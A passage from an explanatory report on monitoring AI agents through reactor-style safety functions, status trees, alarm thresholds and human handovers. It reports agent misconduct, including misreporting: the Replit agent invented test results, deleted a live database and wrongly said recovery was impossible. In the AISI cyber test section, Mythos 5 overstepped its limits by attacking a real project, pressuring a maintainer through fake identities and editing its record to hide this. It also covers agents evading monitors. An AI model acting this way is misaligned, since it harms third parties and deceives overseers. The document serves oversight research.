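where the matrix $\Sigma$ records how the readings vary together. Engineers can apply the formula to activations, but Dubey used it on outside readings. A version based on changes between steps ranked safe and unsafe runs no better than chance in one of the collections labelled by other researchers.

Distance also measures how unusual a run is, not how harmful, a weakness it shares with network anomaly detectors. When Dubey moved the main monitor to a different AI model without recalibrating it, it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on the new model largely fixed this, but a company would need a new set of healthy runs after each such change.

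### Is the run failing, or is the task just hard?

Many studies report impressive results in predicting agent failure. They usually give an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 after just one round of a text-based game, using probes on a small model.

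Such a detector may only have learned which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a detector ignores the runs and rates every attempt at the second task as riskier. Of the 100 ways to pair a failure with a success, it ranks 81 correctly, gets one wrong and ties on 18. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

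$$\frac{81 + 0.5\times18}{100} = 0.90.$$

However, the detector cannot predict which attempt at either task will fail. A supervisor could use it to decide which tasks need extra care, but not when to stop a particular run.

The researchers therefore compared failed and successful attempts by the same agent at the same task. Early in a run, the monitors they tested mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and probes on internal activity averaged about 0.51. Waiting helped a little on one set of runs, where the score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures were harder to predict in stronger agents. Across 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

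This is good evidence against relying on early failure alarms, and it casts doubt on the early results from *Doomed from the Start*. It doesn't rule out internal readings altogether. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) warn in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that much reported success at detecting failures comes from failing runs being longer. They still found that internal readings detected failed runs better than run length or text similarity did.

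This criticism also applies less to the sabotage probes, because their harmless examples included earlier steps from the same runs. The probes were used to detect sabotage that had already happened, which should be easier than predicting a failure.

### Why a good ranking can still give a bad alarm

A detector that ranks runs well can still fail once a threshold is set. If six of 100 harmless runs score 0.99, the other 94 score 0.1, and every harmful run scores 0.9, the detector correctly ranks 94% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless run. But keeping false alarms to at most 5% of harmless runs requires a threshold above 0.99, which misses every harmful run.

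*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result. Gao used a probe to predict whether an agent would obey hostile instructions in the tool results it read. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a setpoint intended for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. At setpoints intended for 10%, the main monitors had false alarm rates of 19–20%. The test had slightly fewer harmful cases than planned and used one small model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

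False alarms also build up when a monitor checks every step. At 1% per step, a harmless run of 50 steps has a

$$1-0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent. If they cluster in the same runs, the chance could be as low as 1%. The 1% rate for the sabotage probes was per step, so it could still mean frequent interruptions on long jobs.

Setting a reliable limit takes many harmless examples. Suppose engineers place it at the highest score among $n$ independent harmless runs. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, they need $(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05$. That means 59 runs for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. The runs must also resemble the agent's later runs, which nobody can guarantee when the agent faces unfamiliar situations.

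### Can an agent learn to keep its readings normal?

Reactor instruments can fail, but an agent, unlike a reactor, might learn to keep its readings in the normal range. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks without interrupting anyone, interruptions would fall whether training made the agent more competent or just made it report higher confidence and ask for help less often. Supervisors have also looked for warnings in the written reasoning that many models produce before they act, but this reasoning is becoming less informative.

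Stated confidence and requests for help are the readings most exposed to this problem, because the agent produces them itself. Internal readings are less exposed, since the agent doesn't write them out. But further training can change the activations a probe relies on, so developers would need to retest the probe after each round of training.

The best response is to take readings from sources the agent cannot alter. The booking company can get its record count from the database, its spending from the cloud provider's bill and its refunds from the bank. The agent should not have permission to edit these records or the program that checks them. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that evidence from outside the model's own account should establish whether a task succeeded and what side effects it had. Their review finds that agents have gained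 new ways to act faster than researchers have demonstrated ways to verify the results.

Outside readings still miss some failures. If the booking system returns a wrong but plausible price, the agent's total will match the record, and only a second source would reveal the error. None of the monitors Dubey tested that check each step for surprises detected slow changes of goal. An agent can also cause harm while every reading stays within its limits, whether by accident or because the agent has learned the limits. Combining several readings would help, provided they don't all miss the same failures.

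Many failures leave evidence that nobody acts on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that could have been used to stop the run. In about a third of the runs, the agents or their checks detected a problem but did not correct the error. The evidence is easier to spot in hindsight, and a study of failed runs alone cannot show how often similar evidence appears in successful ones. Still, the findings suggest designers could catch many more failures by using the records they already have.

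## Can a set of safety functions be defined for an AI agent?

Designers can define a set of safety functions for an AI agent, and monitoring them would catch some failures that nobody had listed in advance. But designers can't yet argue that the set is complete, whereas Farley's engineers could for the reactor core. Nobody seems to have published a ranked set of functions for agents in general, with status trees like a reactor's, although several proposals contain parts of such a set.

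### Envelopes and invariants

People who compare AI with nuclear power have mostly borrowed ideas other than safety functions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews their work and finds that papers on domestic safety often focus on risk management, regulation and incident reporting. *NuHF Claw* (2026) combines agents with reactor procedures, but it puts an AI assistant in a nuclear control room and applies safety gates to the assistant's recommendations.

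Operating envelopes come closer to safety functions. An envelope describes the conditions in which a system counts as safe. *Safe-SDL* (2026) defines one for laboratories run by AI. Each limit $i$ has a function $h_i(x)$ that is negative when the laboratory's state $x$ breaks the limit, so the safe set is

$$\mathcal{S} = \bigcap_i \{x : h_i(x) \ge 0\}.$$

For example, if a reaction must stay below 80°C and 2 bar, the two functions are $h_1 = 80 - T$ and $h_2 = 2 - p$. The envelope includes only states from which the laboratory can keep the reaction within both limits. A flask at 79°C that is heating too fast to control is outside the envelope, even though it currently meets both limits.

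Envelopes for software agents consist mostly of rules. The envelope in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must hold in every run, and the regulations that apply. Under *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a developer could then claim that the system is safe while it stays inside a tested envelope, and that it moves to a safe state when it leaves, for example by halting or handing over to a human.

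Other proposals use invariants, conditions that must hold at every step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) uses an invariant as an action gate, so an irreversible action runs only if a human has authorised it. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) recommends enforcing invariants on tool calls from outside the agent, so that they hold regardless of what happens inside the model.

*AgentTrust* (2026) applies invariants to the monitor as well. Its software checks an agent's commands against 170 rules and passes ambiguous commands to a language model. If that model is unreachable, the command goes to review, so a broken monitor doesn't silently let it through.

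*LLM agents security duality* (2026) comes closest to listing safety functions for an AI agent. Its four "design imperatives" are to protect the agent's memory from contamination, confine the agent to the tools it needs, monitor long runs and roll back errors, and control what agents pass to one another. A designer can use these to decide what to build, but they lack the reading and limit that a reactor operator has for each function, and the rule about which problem to deal with first.

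### Five functions for an agent

The set below is an original illustration of what a fuller version might look like. Nobody has tested it on working agents.

| Function, in order of priority | What it means | A reading from outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop the agent | A supervisor can halt it and revoke its access | Days since the last successful stop test |
| People can see what it does | A log that the agent can't edit records every action | Tool calls missing from the log |
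| It stays within its permissions | It uses only approved systems, accounts and operations | Actions outside the approved list |
| Its effects can be undone | A backup or undo window covers each change | Age of the last backup that staff have restored successfully |
| Its record matches reality | Its claims agree with files and tool results | Contradictions found |

The ability to stop the agent comes first because the response to every other problem depends on it. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells operators to test emergency shutdown and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. The ability to see what the agent is doing comes second because the remaining readings rely on the log. The log should record actions as well as the model's written reasoning, because UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that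 several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

The fourth reading has to come from the backup system. After the Replit agent deleted a live database in 2025, it reported that recovery was impossible, which was wrong, according to *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*

### Two status trees

Each tree works like one of Farley's. A program asks the questions in order and stops at the first "yes". Here is the tree for permissions:

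| Check | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent completed an action outside its approved list? | Red | Revoke its credentials, cut its network connection and call the supervisor |
| Has the software blocked three or more such actions this session? | Orange | Pause the work until a person has read the attempts |
| Has it blocked one or two? | Yellow | Refuse the action, notify the supervisor and let other work continue |
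| None of these | Green | Continue |

The tree for the record counts mismatches, meaning claims or commands that contradict evidence already in the log:

| Check | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent reported an action or test result that the log contradicts? | Red | Suspend its write access and recheck all its reports from the session |
| Have there been two or more other mismatches? | Orange | Pause before the next change while a person checks the agent's claims |
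| Has there been one? | Yellow | Show the agent the evidence and make it check again before continuing |
| None of these | Green | Continue |

If several trees need attention, the supervisor deals with every red before any orange, as at Farley.

The Replit incident suggests how the second tree could help before any damage occurs. The agent invented data and test results before it deleted the database. A program that compared its reported test results with the actual output would have shown red, and the response would have suspended the write access that the agent later used.

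### A coding agent misreads a path

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* describes a milder case, a recorded coding session in which an agent worked on the Azure SDK for Java, a set of programming tools from Microsoft. A search had already located a script, but 5.3 minutes into the session the agent tried to read it using a path with an extra folder, and the read failed. About three minutes later, the agent reported that authenticated setup for npm, a program that installs software packages, was missing, but the source code it had inspected contained that setup before the installation command.

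The failed read contradicts the earlier search, so the record tree turns yellow at 5.3 minutes. The false report is a second mismatch and turns the tree orange at 8.4 minutes. A person would then check the agent's claims before the agent changed anything else, perhaps in time to stop it from adding a setup step that already existed.

A scenario list would probably have missed the first error, because few people would write an emergency entry for a wrong file path. An entry such as "the agent reports a missing component that exists" would cover the second error. Using it would require the same comparison with the source code, but it could give the supervisor a more specific instruction: open the file and check the lines before the installation command.

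The tree's result depends on a monitor detecting both errors. A program can easily detect a failed read and compare the path with an earlier search result. It can catch the false report only if it recognises that particular lines of code amount to authenticated setup. The researchers labelled the errors after reviewing their context, sometimes using evidence from later in the session. A live monitor that missed the second error would have stayed at yellow.

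The same dataset gives some idea of where to put the setpoint. Of 78 sessions the researchers held out for testing their models, 49 had no labelled errors, 21 had one and eight had more than one. Pausing at the first error would interrupt 29 sessions (37%), while pausing at the second would interrupt eight (10%), which is why the tree turns orange at two errors.

That choice keeps interruptions down but doesn't show that two is the right number. The researchers excluded sessions with too little evidence to label, and the labels don't show which errors led to harm. So nobody can calculate a false alarm rate or a miss rate from the labels.

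### A cyber test with the internet switched on

A much more serious case began on July 25, 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had given agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

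In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had not told them to avoid real targets. A check that fired on any internet connection would therefore have fired during permitted work. A useful boundary check would have had to define at least three things:

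| Part of the boundary | Permitted | Forbidden | What an agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of attack | Machines on the simulated network | Everything else | Submitted malicious code to a real project |
| Use of the internet | Downloading tools | Creating accounts, posting, and sending messages or files | Pressured a maintainer through fake identities |
| Route | The institute's own gateway | Anonymity networks | Sent data through Tor, which disguises where traffic comes from |

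With these definitions, the permissions tree would have turned yellow if the gateway blocked the first forbidden action, or red if the action went through. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules, while in others it had the instructions it needed and still went outside them. The boundary check would have applied in the same way to both, so no one would have needed to establish the agent's motive.

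Enforcing the boundary would take more work than writing it down. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a gateway would have to decrypt it to tell a download from a post. Even a download request can carry stolen data in its web address. AISI could have avoided both problems by giving the agents copies of approved tools and no internet access, but it wanted them to have the resources of a capable human attacker.

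A symptom-based trigger did end the incident. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the alert came up to three days after the first unsanctioned actions, because the monitoring was not designed to track the test as it ran. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring that the institute has since added.

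A scenario list written before the test would probably have included an agent breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. The agents never broke out, so that entry would not have triggered an escalation. An entry for attacks on real people would have covered the case, but AISI had not anticipated agents using their access this way. The attacks were also hard to recognise from the agent's account, because Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas".

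In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers tested how far evidence could correct that view. They replayed the run in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even after 16 edits.

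When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the agent still attacked in three of 25 runs. A company would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where it might work better. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Markovic, 2026) reports that this model also attacked out-of-scope software in AISI's simulations. Software outside the agent therefore has to enforce the boundary, and the agent's opinion of what is in scope should not be one of the readings.

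The check would have been simpler in four other incidents, which Anthropic found in cybersecurity tests run by a partner. Claude was supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the internet. In those tests, any connection to a public address could have turned the tree red.

Even so, the check would need to read network records as well as text. Anthropic later searched a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and the first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A second scan by Claude found the four incidents again and no others as severe. The first scan probably flagged so many partly because a transcript can mention a web address without the agent having connected to it.

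### Advice that leaves every function green

An agent can cause some kinds of harm without crossing a boundary. Suppose a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a pharmacy's agent what to take for a sore knee, and the agent recommends ibuprofen. This would be reasonable advice for many people, but taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

Every safety function remains satisfied. The pharmacist can stop the agent and read the conversation, and the agent has permission to answer questions. It has changed no records, so the pharmacy has nothing to restore. Its log accurately shows what it recommended.

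Nobody can undo a swallowed tablet, but if the pharmacy therefore counted every reply as an irreversible effect, the fourth function's tree would turn red in every conversation. A sixth function, "its advice is correct", would state the right goal but provide no way to measure it. To check the advice, somebody or something has to know the right answer for this customer.

A scenario entry can supply that knowledge: "if a customer who takes a blood thinner asks about painkillers, pass the conversation to a pharmacist". A program can apply it by matching the names of medicines against a list of dangerous combinations. The entry works because pharmacists already know the danger. It would miss a customer who mentioned only "heart tablets", and it would not cover a combination that nobody yet knew was dangerous.

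The pharmacy could use an action gate, like the mandatory review Sato proposes, and send every medical question to a human. That would catch both customers, but the pharmacy would lose most of the benefit of having the agent.

### Can anyone show that the set is complete?

Farley's engineers derived their safety functions from physical barriers, but there is no comparable starting point for deriving them from the harm an agent could cause. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that designers cannot list every way an agent could fail, because the range is open-ended.

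The existing lists also differ in scope. The four imperatives in *LLM agents security duality* cover messages between agents, which the five functions above omit.

That omission would have mattered in the AISI test. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The permissions tree should have caught the first agent's posts, but a supervisor who dealt only with that agent would have left its instructions online for the next one.

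Security researchers have found gaps of this kind by mapping defences. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) arranges them in a grid of 28 cells, according to which layer of an agent system an attack targets and how the attack unfolds over time. Seven cells have no defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of them. Even a complete set of defences wouldn't cover honest mistakes, because the grid only includes attacks.

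The best reply starts from the routes by which an agent can affect the world. An agent on a properly isolated machine can change other systems only through its tools, credentials and connections. Engineers can list those, so they could argue that every change the agent makes must pass through a checkpoint where the permissions tree applies, which is the closest thing an agent has to a containment wall.

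The completeness argument depends on the isolation, which failed unnoticed in Anthropic's four incidents. It also covers only changes to other systems. But an agent can cause harm through text that people read, as the pharmacy's agent does, and that harm depends on the text's content and on what the reader does next. So the argument is plausible for an agent that maintains a database and weak for one that gives advice.

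Reactor safety functions have gaps too. Farley's set, for example, left out the spent fuel pool. An incomplete set can still be useful, as long as nobody treats five green lights as proof that nothing is wrong.

### Setpoints without physics

Many of Farley's setpoints follow from the physics of water, but no physical law determines how many blocked actions to allow an agent. The limit of three in the permissions tree comes from Anthropic's rule for consecutive refusals, and another company might reasonably choose two or ten.

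The right limit can also change as models improve, unlike a limit set by a boiling point. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew.

But many of the most useful limits don't require fine judgement. In a test where agents may only download tools, even one newly created account is too many, so the setpoint for completed actions outside the approved list is zero. The difficulty is then deciding which actions to approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a narrow scope makes an agent easier to control but less useful for general work. It suits a customer service agent with standard answers better than a personal assistant.

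When a limit needs a number, a company can compare costs, as it would when setting a confidence threshold. If a check costs $5 and an error costs $100, the agent should pause at the second mismatch when more than 5% of sessions that reach that point would otherwise end in the error. The company would have to estimate that percentage from its own records, and the estimate might not hold for a new model or an unfamiliar task.

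The contrast with reactors is also less sharp than it seems. Farley's engineers chose their 5% power limit partly for readability. When an agent controls physical equipment, as in *Safe-SDL*, its designers can use temperature and pressure limits directly.

### Where can an agent stop safely?

Like shutting down a reactor, stopping an agent can leave a hazard behind. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' activity was still visible on GitHub, which hosted the project. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and to notify the people they had contacted.

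An interruption can itself create the hazard. Suppose the booking company's agent is charging 1,000 customers for deposits and marking each booking as paid. If the supervisor stops the agent after it charges a customer but before it marks the booking as paid, the next agent may charge that customer again. Revoking access halfway through a password change could lock everyone out of the database.

For this reason, a safe state has to be designed before the agent starts. A safe state is a condition the system can be left in while people work out what happened. For the deposits, the company could give each charge a unique reference so that the payment provider rejects duplicates. For changes inside the database, it could group the steps so that the software either completes or reverses them all. The red response could then stop the agent at any moment without leaving a record half changed.

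Several proposals describe states between full operation and shutdown. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a "safe-halt path" for an agent that monitors equipment. When data is missing or the evidence conflicts, the agent takes no physical action, briefly explains the problem and passes it to a human. Under *AGENTSAFE* (2025), an agent that behaves abnormally moves to a restricted mode, such as read-only, while the software quarantines any tool or data source involved. For example, a medical agent that tries to open the records of another clinician's patients can continue only in a limited diagnostic mode.

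Read-only mode would have been a good safe state for the coding agent, which could have kept inspecting files while someone checked its claims. It would have been a poor one for Mythos 5, because an agent that can still read web pages can look up its next target and send information out in the URLs it requests. The response to a red permissions tree therefore has to cut off the agent's network access as well as its ability to make changes.

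Some jobs have no harmless stopping point. If an agent is directing ambulances, callers need someone to take over as soon as it stops, just as a reactor core needs cooling water after shutdown. A company deploying such an agent would need trained staff or a simpler backup system ready before the agent started.

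## What happens after a symptom trigger calls a human?

The human will usually find nothing wrong. Serious harm is rare in an agent's ordinary work, so even an accurate trigger produces far more false alarms than real ones. When something is wrong, the person called often has to judge unfamiliar work within minutes and without written instructions.

### Why most calls are false

Suppose that one session in 10,000 is harmful, and that a trigger fires in 95% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, the trigger catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also fires in 9,999 harmless ones. The share of calls that are real is

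$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{call}) = \frac{0.0001\times0.95}{0.0001\times0.95+0.9999\times0.01}\approx 0.94\%,$$

or about 105 false calls for each true one. Catching every harmful session would raise this share only to 0.99%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about network security. In its example, a small computer network logs a million records a day, of which about 20 belong to attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every attack could raise false alarms on only about one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such a low rate, and expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would quickly learn to ignore every alarm.

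The share of real calls also depends on how risky the work is. With a trigger that catches 95% of harm:

| Harmful sessions | Real calls at a 1% false alarm rate | Real calls at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |

In some kinds of work, agents take unsanctioned actions far more often than in one session in 10,000. In UK AISI's cyber test, they did so in 10 of 122 runs, so about 89% of the alarms from a trigger with a 1% false alarm rate would have been correct. A company will therefore waste fewer calls if it reserves a trigger for risky work, such as sessions where the agent can reach a live database.

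Checking false calls can also be worth the cost. At the earlier cost of $5 per check, finding one real case in 106 calls costs about $530. That is worthwhile if it prevents a $50,000 loss, but not a $100 one. This calculation holds only if the supervisor checks the hundredth call as carefully as the first.

### Combining twenty signs

Watching more signs catches more kinds of harm, but the false alarms add up. If a company monitors twenty independent signs, each with a 0.1% false alarm rate, at least one will fire in

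$$1-0.999^{20}\approx 2\%$$

of harmless sessions. The company could instead call a human only when two signs fire in the same session. That would happen in about 0.02% of harmless sessions, a hundredth as many.

Requiring two signs before calling a human means missing more harmful sessions. Suppose a harmful session affects three of the twenty signs, and each of the three fires 60% of the time. At least one fires in 94% of harmful sessions, but at least two fire in only 65%, so the miss rate rises from 6% to 35%. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, requiring two signs also raises the share of calls that involve a harmful session from about 0.5% to 26%.

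Real signs are unlikely to be independent. A large but legitimate data migration could increase spending, deletions and repeated tool calls together, so two signs would coincide in harmless sessions more often than calculated. Some signs are also serious enough to need a response on their own. A company might wait for a second sign after a burst of failed calls, but it shouldn't wait after an agent uses a forbidden credential.

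### Filtering calls before they reach a person

A second check can remove many false alarms, although the one in Claude Code's auto mode nearly tripled the misses. Auto mode also lets the agent try another approach before it calls a human. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a blocked action. Calling a human for every block would have interrupted someone in each of those sessions.

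An agent that is allowed to retry may find a harmful route that the classifier misses. Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, but this instruction works only if the agent follows it. When Claude Code runs without a user present, repeated blocks end the process because there is nobody to ask.

Security researchers have looked for similar compromises. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

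Software can also pause the agent before calling a human. If the agent can stop safely, the pause makes the call less urgent, and one supervisor can work through several calls in turn. But pauses delay the agent's work. With 10,000 harmless sessions a month and a 1% false alarm rate, the software would pause 100 sessions unnecessarily. If each waited half an hour for a human, the agents would lose 50 hours of work a month.

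### Do supervisors read what they approve?

Most of the evidence on supervisors comes from action gates. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own care, so they likely review requests less carefully than they reported.

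The survey also gives some reason to expect that people will pay more attention to a well-chosen alarm. About 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

Repetition makes people less careful. In Anthropic's test, paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, although plans may also contain more to disagree with.

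Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Yan compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
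|---|---|---|
| The participant approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model screens the actions first | 10 | 54% |
| The participant sets rules in advance | 11 | 40% |

People who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each decision. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, but those who saw fewer prompts did not block more of these actions. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about a full day's work.

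The advance rules did worst because participants mostly postponed the decision. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about unrequested actions, participants approved two-thirds of them. This comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one because Yan later recruited extra people for the group that set rules.

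### How often do people interrupt an agent?

Supervisors can also watch the agent and step in without being called. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) Experienced users also let Claude run with full automatic approval more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for newer users.

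Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The figures on automatic approval date from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default, so they are out of date. The interruption rates may have changed too, since people now see far fewer prompts.

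### How long does it take to understand an agent's work?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long people take to understand an agent that has stopped because of an alarm. Researchers have timed many takeovers of partly automated cars, but *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as ending with the driver's first conscious input, which can come before the driver understands what is happening on the road.

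The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 12 employees of a large technology company to imagine returning to an agent that had finished a web research task, and to decide whether its answer was correct. Participants could see the agent's steps and screenshots and use a browser. Half the answers were wrong.

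With a standard display, participants took nearly four minutes per task and judged the agent's answers correctly 73% of the time. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, raised this to 77%. But the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

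The new display also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside requirements contributed, because they appeared even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement.

These figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants, and a soft five-minute limit may have hurried some of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of programmers, found similar overconfidence. It gave 36 people six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the visible checks but broke a requirement.

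Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A warning might help by prompting people to look harder. Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail. In the task right after such a failure, they also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These groups are small, but the result suggests the extra alertness fades quickly.

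The failed checks in the study came with a comment explaining the problem. Someone who receives only a symptom has to diagnose the problem themselves, which is harder. The study therefore supports using alarms to get people's attention, but it doesn't show that people can work out what went wrong from a symptom alone.

### The missing procedure and crew

When a reading at Farley turned red, a trained crew followed the written restoration procedure that the status tree specified. An alert from an AI agent often reaches a developer who was doing something else, has no procedure and has never practised taking over. Like a hospital alarm that nobody answers, the alert achieves nothing if the developer doesn't know what to do.

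In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of practitioners said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but 63% had doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it claimed. In interviews, people said they understood what they could observe, such as changed files, better than what happened in the background. One found it practically impossible to see what an agent's helper agents were doing.

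Auto mode can widen this gap. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. That user may have spent the last hour on other work, and now has to judge individual commands in a session that has already run into trouble. Users in auto mode should be less tired of prompts than the testers were, but they may also know less about what the agent has been doing.

Companies can borrow part of the reactor approach by writing a short procedure for each symptom. When the booking company's record-count trigger fires, for example, the supervisor might keep the agent's access suspended, check that nothing else is deleting records, and compare a sample of the missing records with the last backup. These steps are useful whatever the cause, and staff could practise them on a test copy.

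### What should a handover without a diagnosis contain?

The handover has to help the supervisor make the next decision in the time available. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) makes this point about cars, and warns that people can rate takeover information more highly without understanding the situation any better. Designers should therefore test whether a handover improves supervisors' decisions, as well as whether supervisors like it.

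The booking company could send something like this:

| Part of the handover | Example |
|---|---|
| The reading and its setpoint | Records fell by 6.2% in one minute; the limit is 5% |
| What the software has stopped | It suspended the agent's database access at 02:14 |
| What is still running | The monthly purge of expired bookings |
| The deadline | The undo window closes in 48 hours |
| What nobody can undo | The agent sent 312 emails to customers |
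| The task and permissions | "Merge duplicate customers", with write access to customer records |
| Recent actions, from the log | 1,240 deletions from a table of 20,000 records |
| The agent's explanation | It reports that all the deleted records were duplicates |
| What nobody has checked | Whether the records were duplicates, and whether the backup works |
| The first step and a contact | Compare ten deleted records with the backup, then call the database owner |

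The cause is missing because nobody knows it yet. The agent's explanation appears separately from the log so that the supervisor doesn't mistake it for fact. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted wrong answers often pointed to how reasonable the agent's process looked. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from its classifier to prevent a similar mistake. The supervisor will probably need the explanation eventually, but should see the log first.

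Reviewers also asked for information that a list of actions leaves out, such as which sources the agent hadn't checked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend distinguishing requirements the agent contradicted from those for which it found no evidence. In the booking example, "no matching duplicate found" could mean that the record was unique or that the agent never finished searching.

The supervisor's answer needs to be clear too. Salerno and colleagues suggest that software should distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the supervisor refuses one deletion, the agent might reasonably try another way to merge the records, but if the supervisor thinks they shouldn't be merged at all, the agent needs to know before it tries anything else.

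Researchers have started to measure the effects of a poor handover, though with agents as the recipients. *Handoff Debt* (2026) defines handoff debt as the extra work a successor does because the handover leaves out information. Its experiments change only the handover, not the unfinished task or the successor. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tests whether the successor can recover the relevant evidence and meet the task's requirements. Researchers could run the same tests with people, who would probably read long logs much more slowly.

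### When should diagnosis begin?

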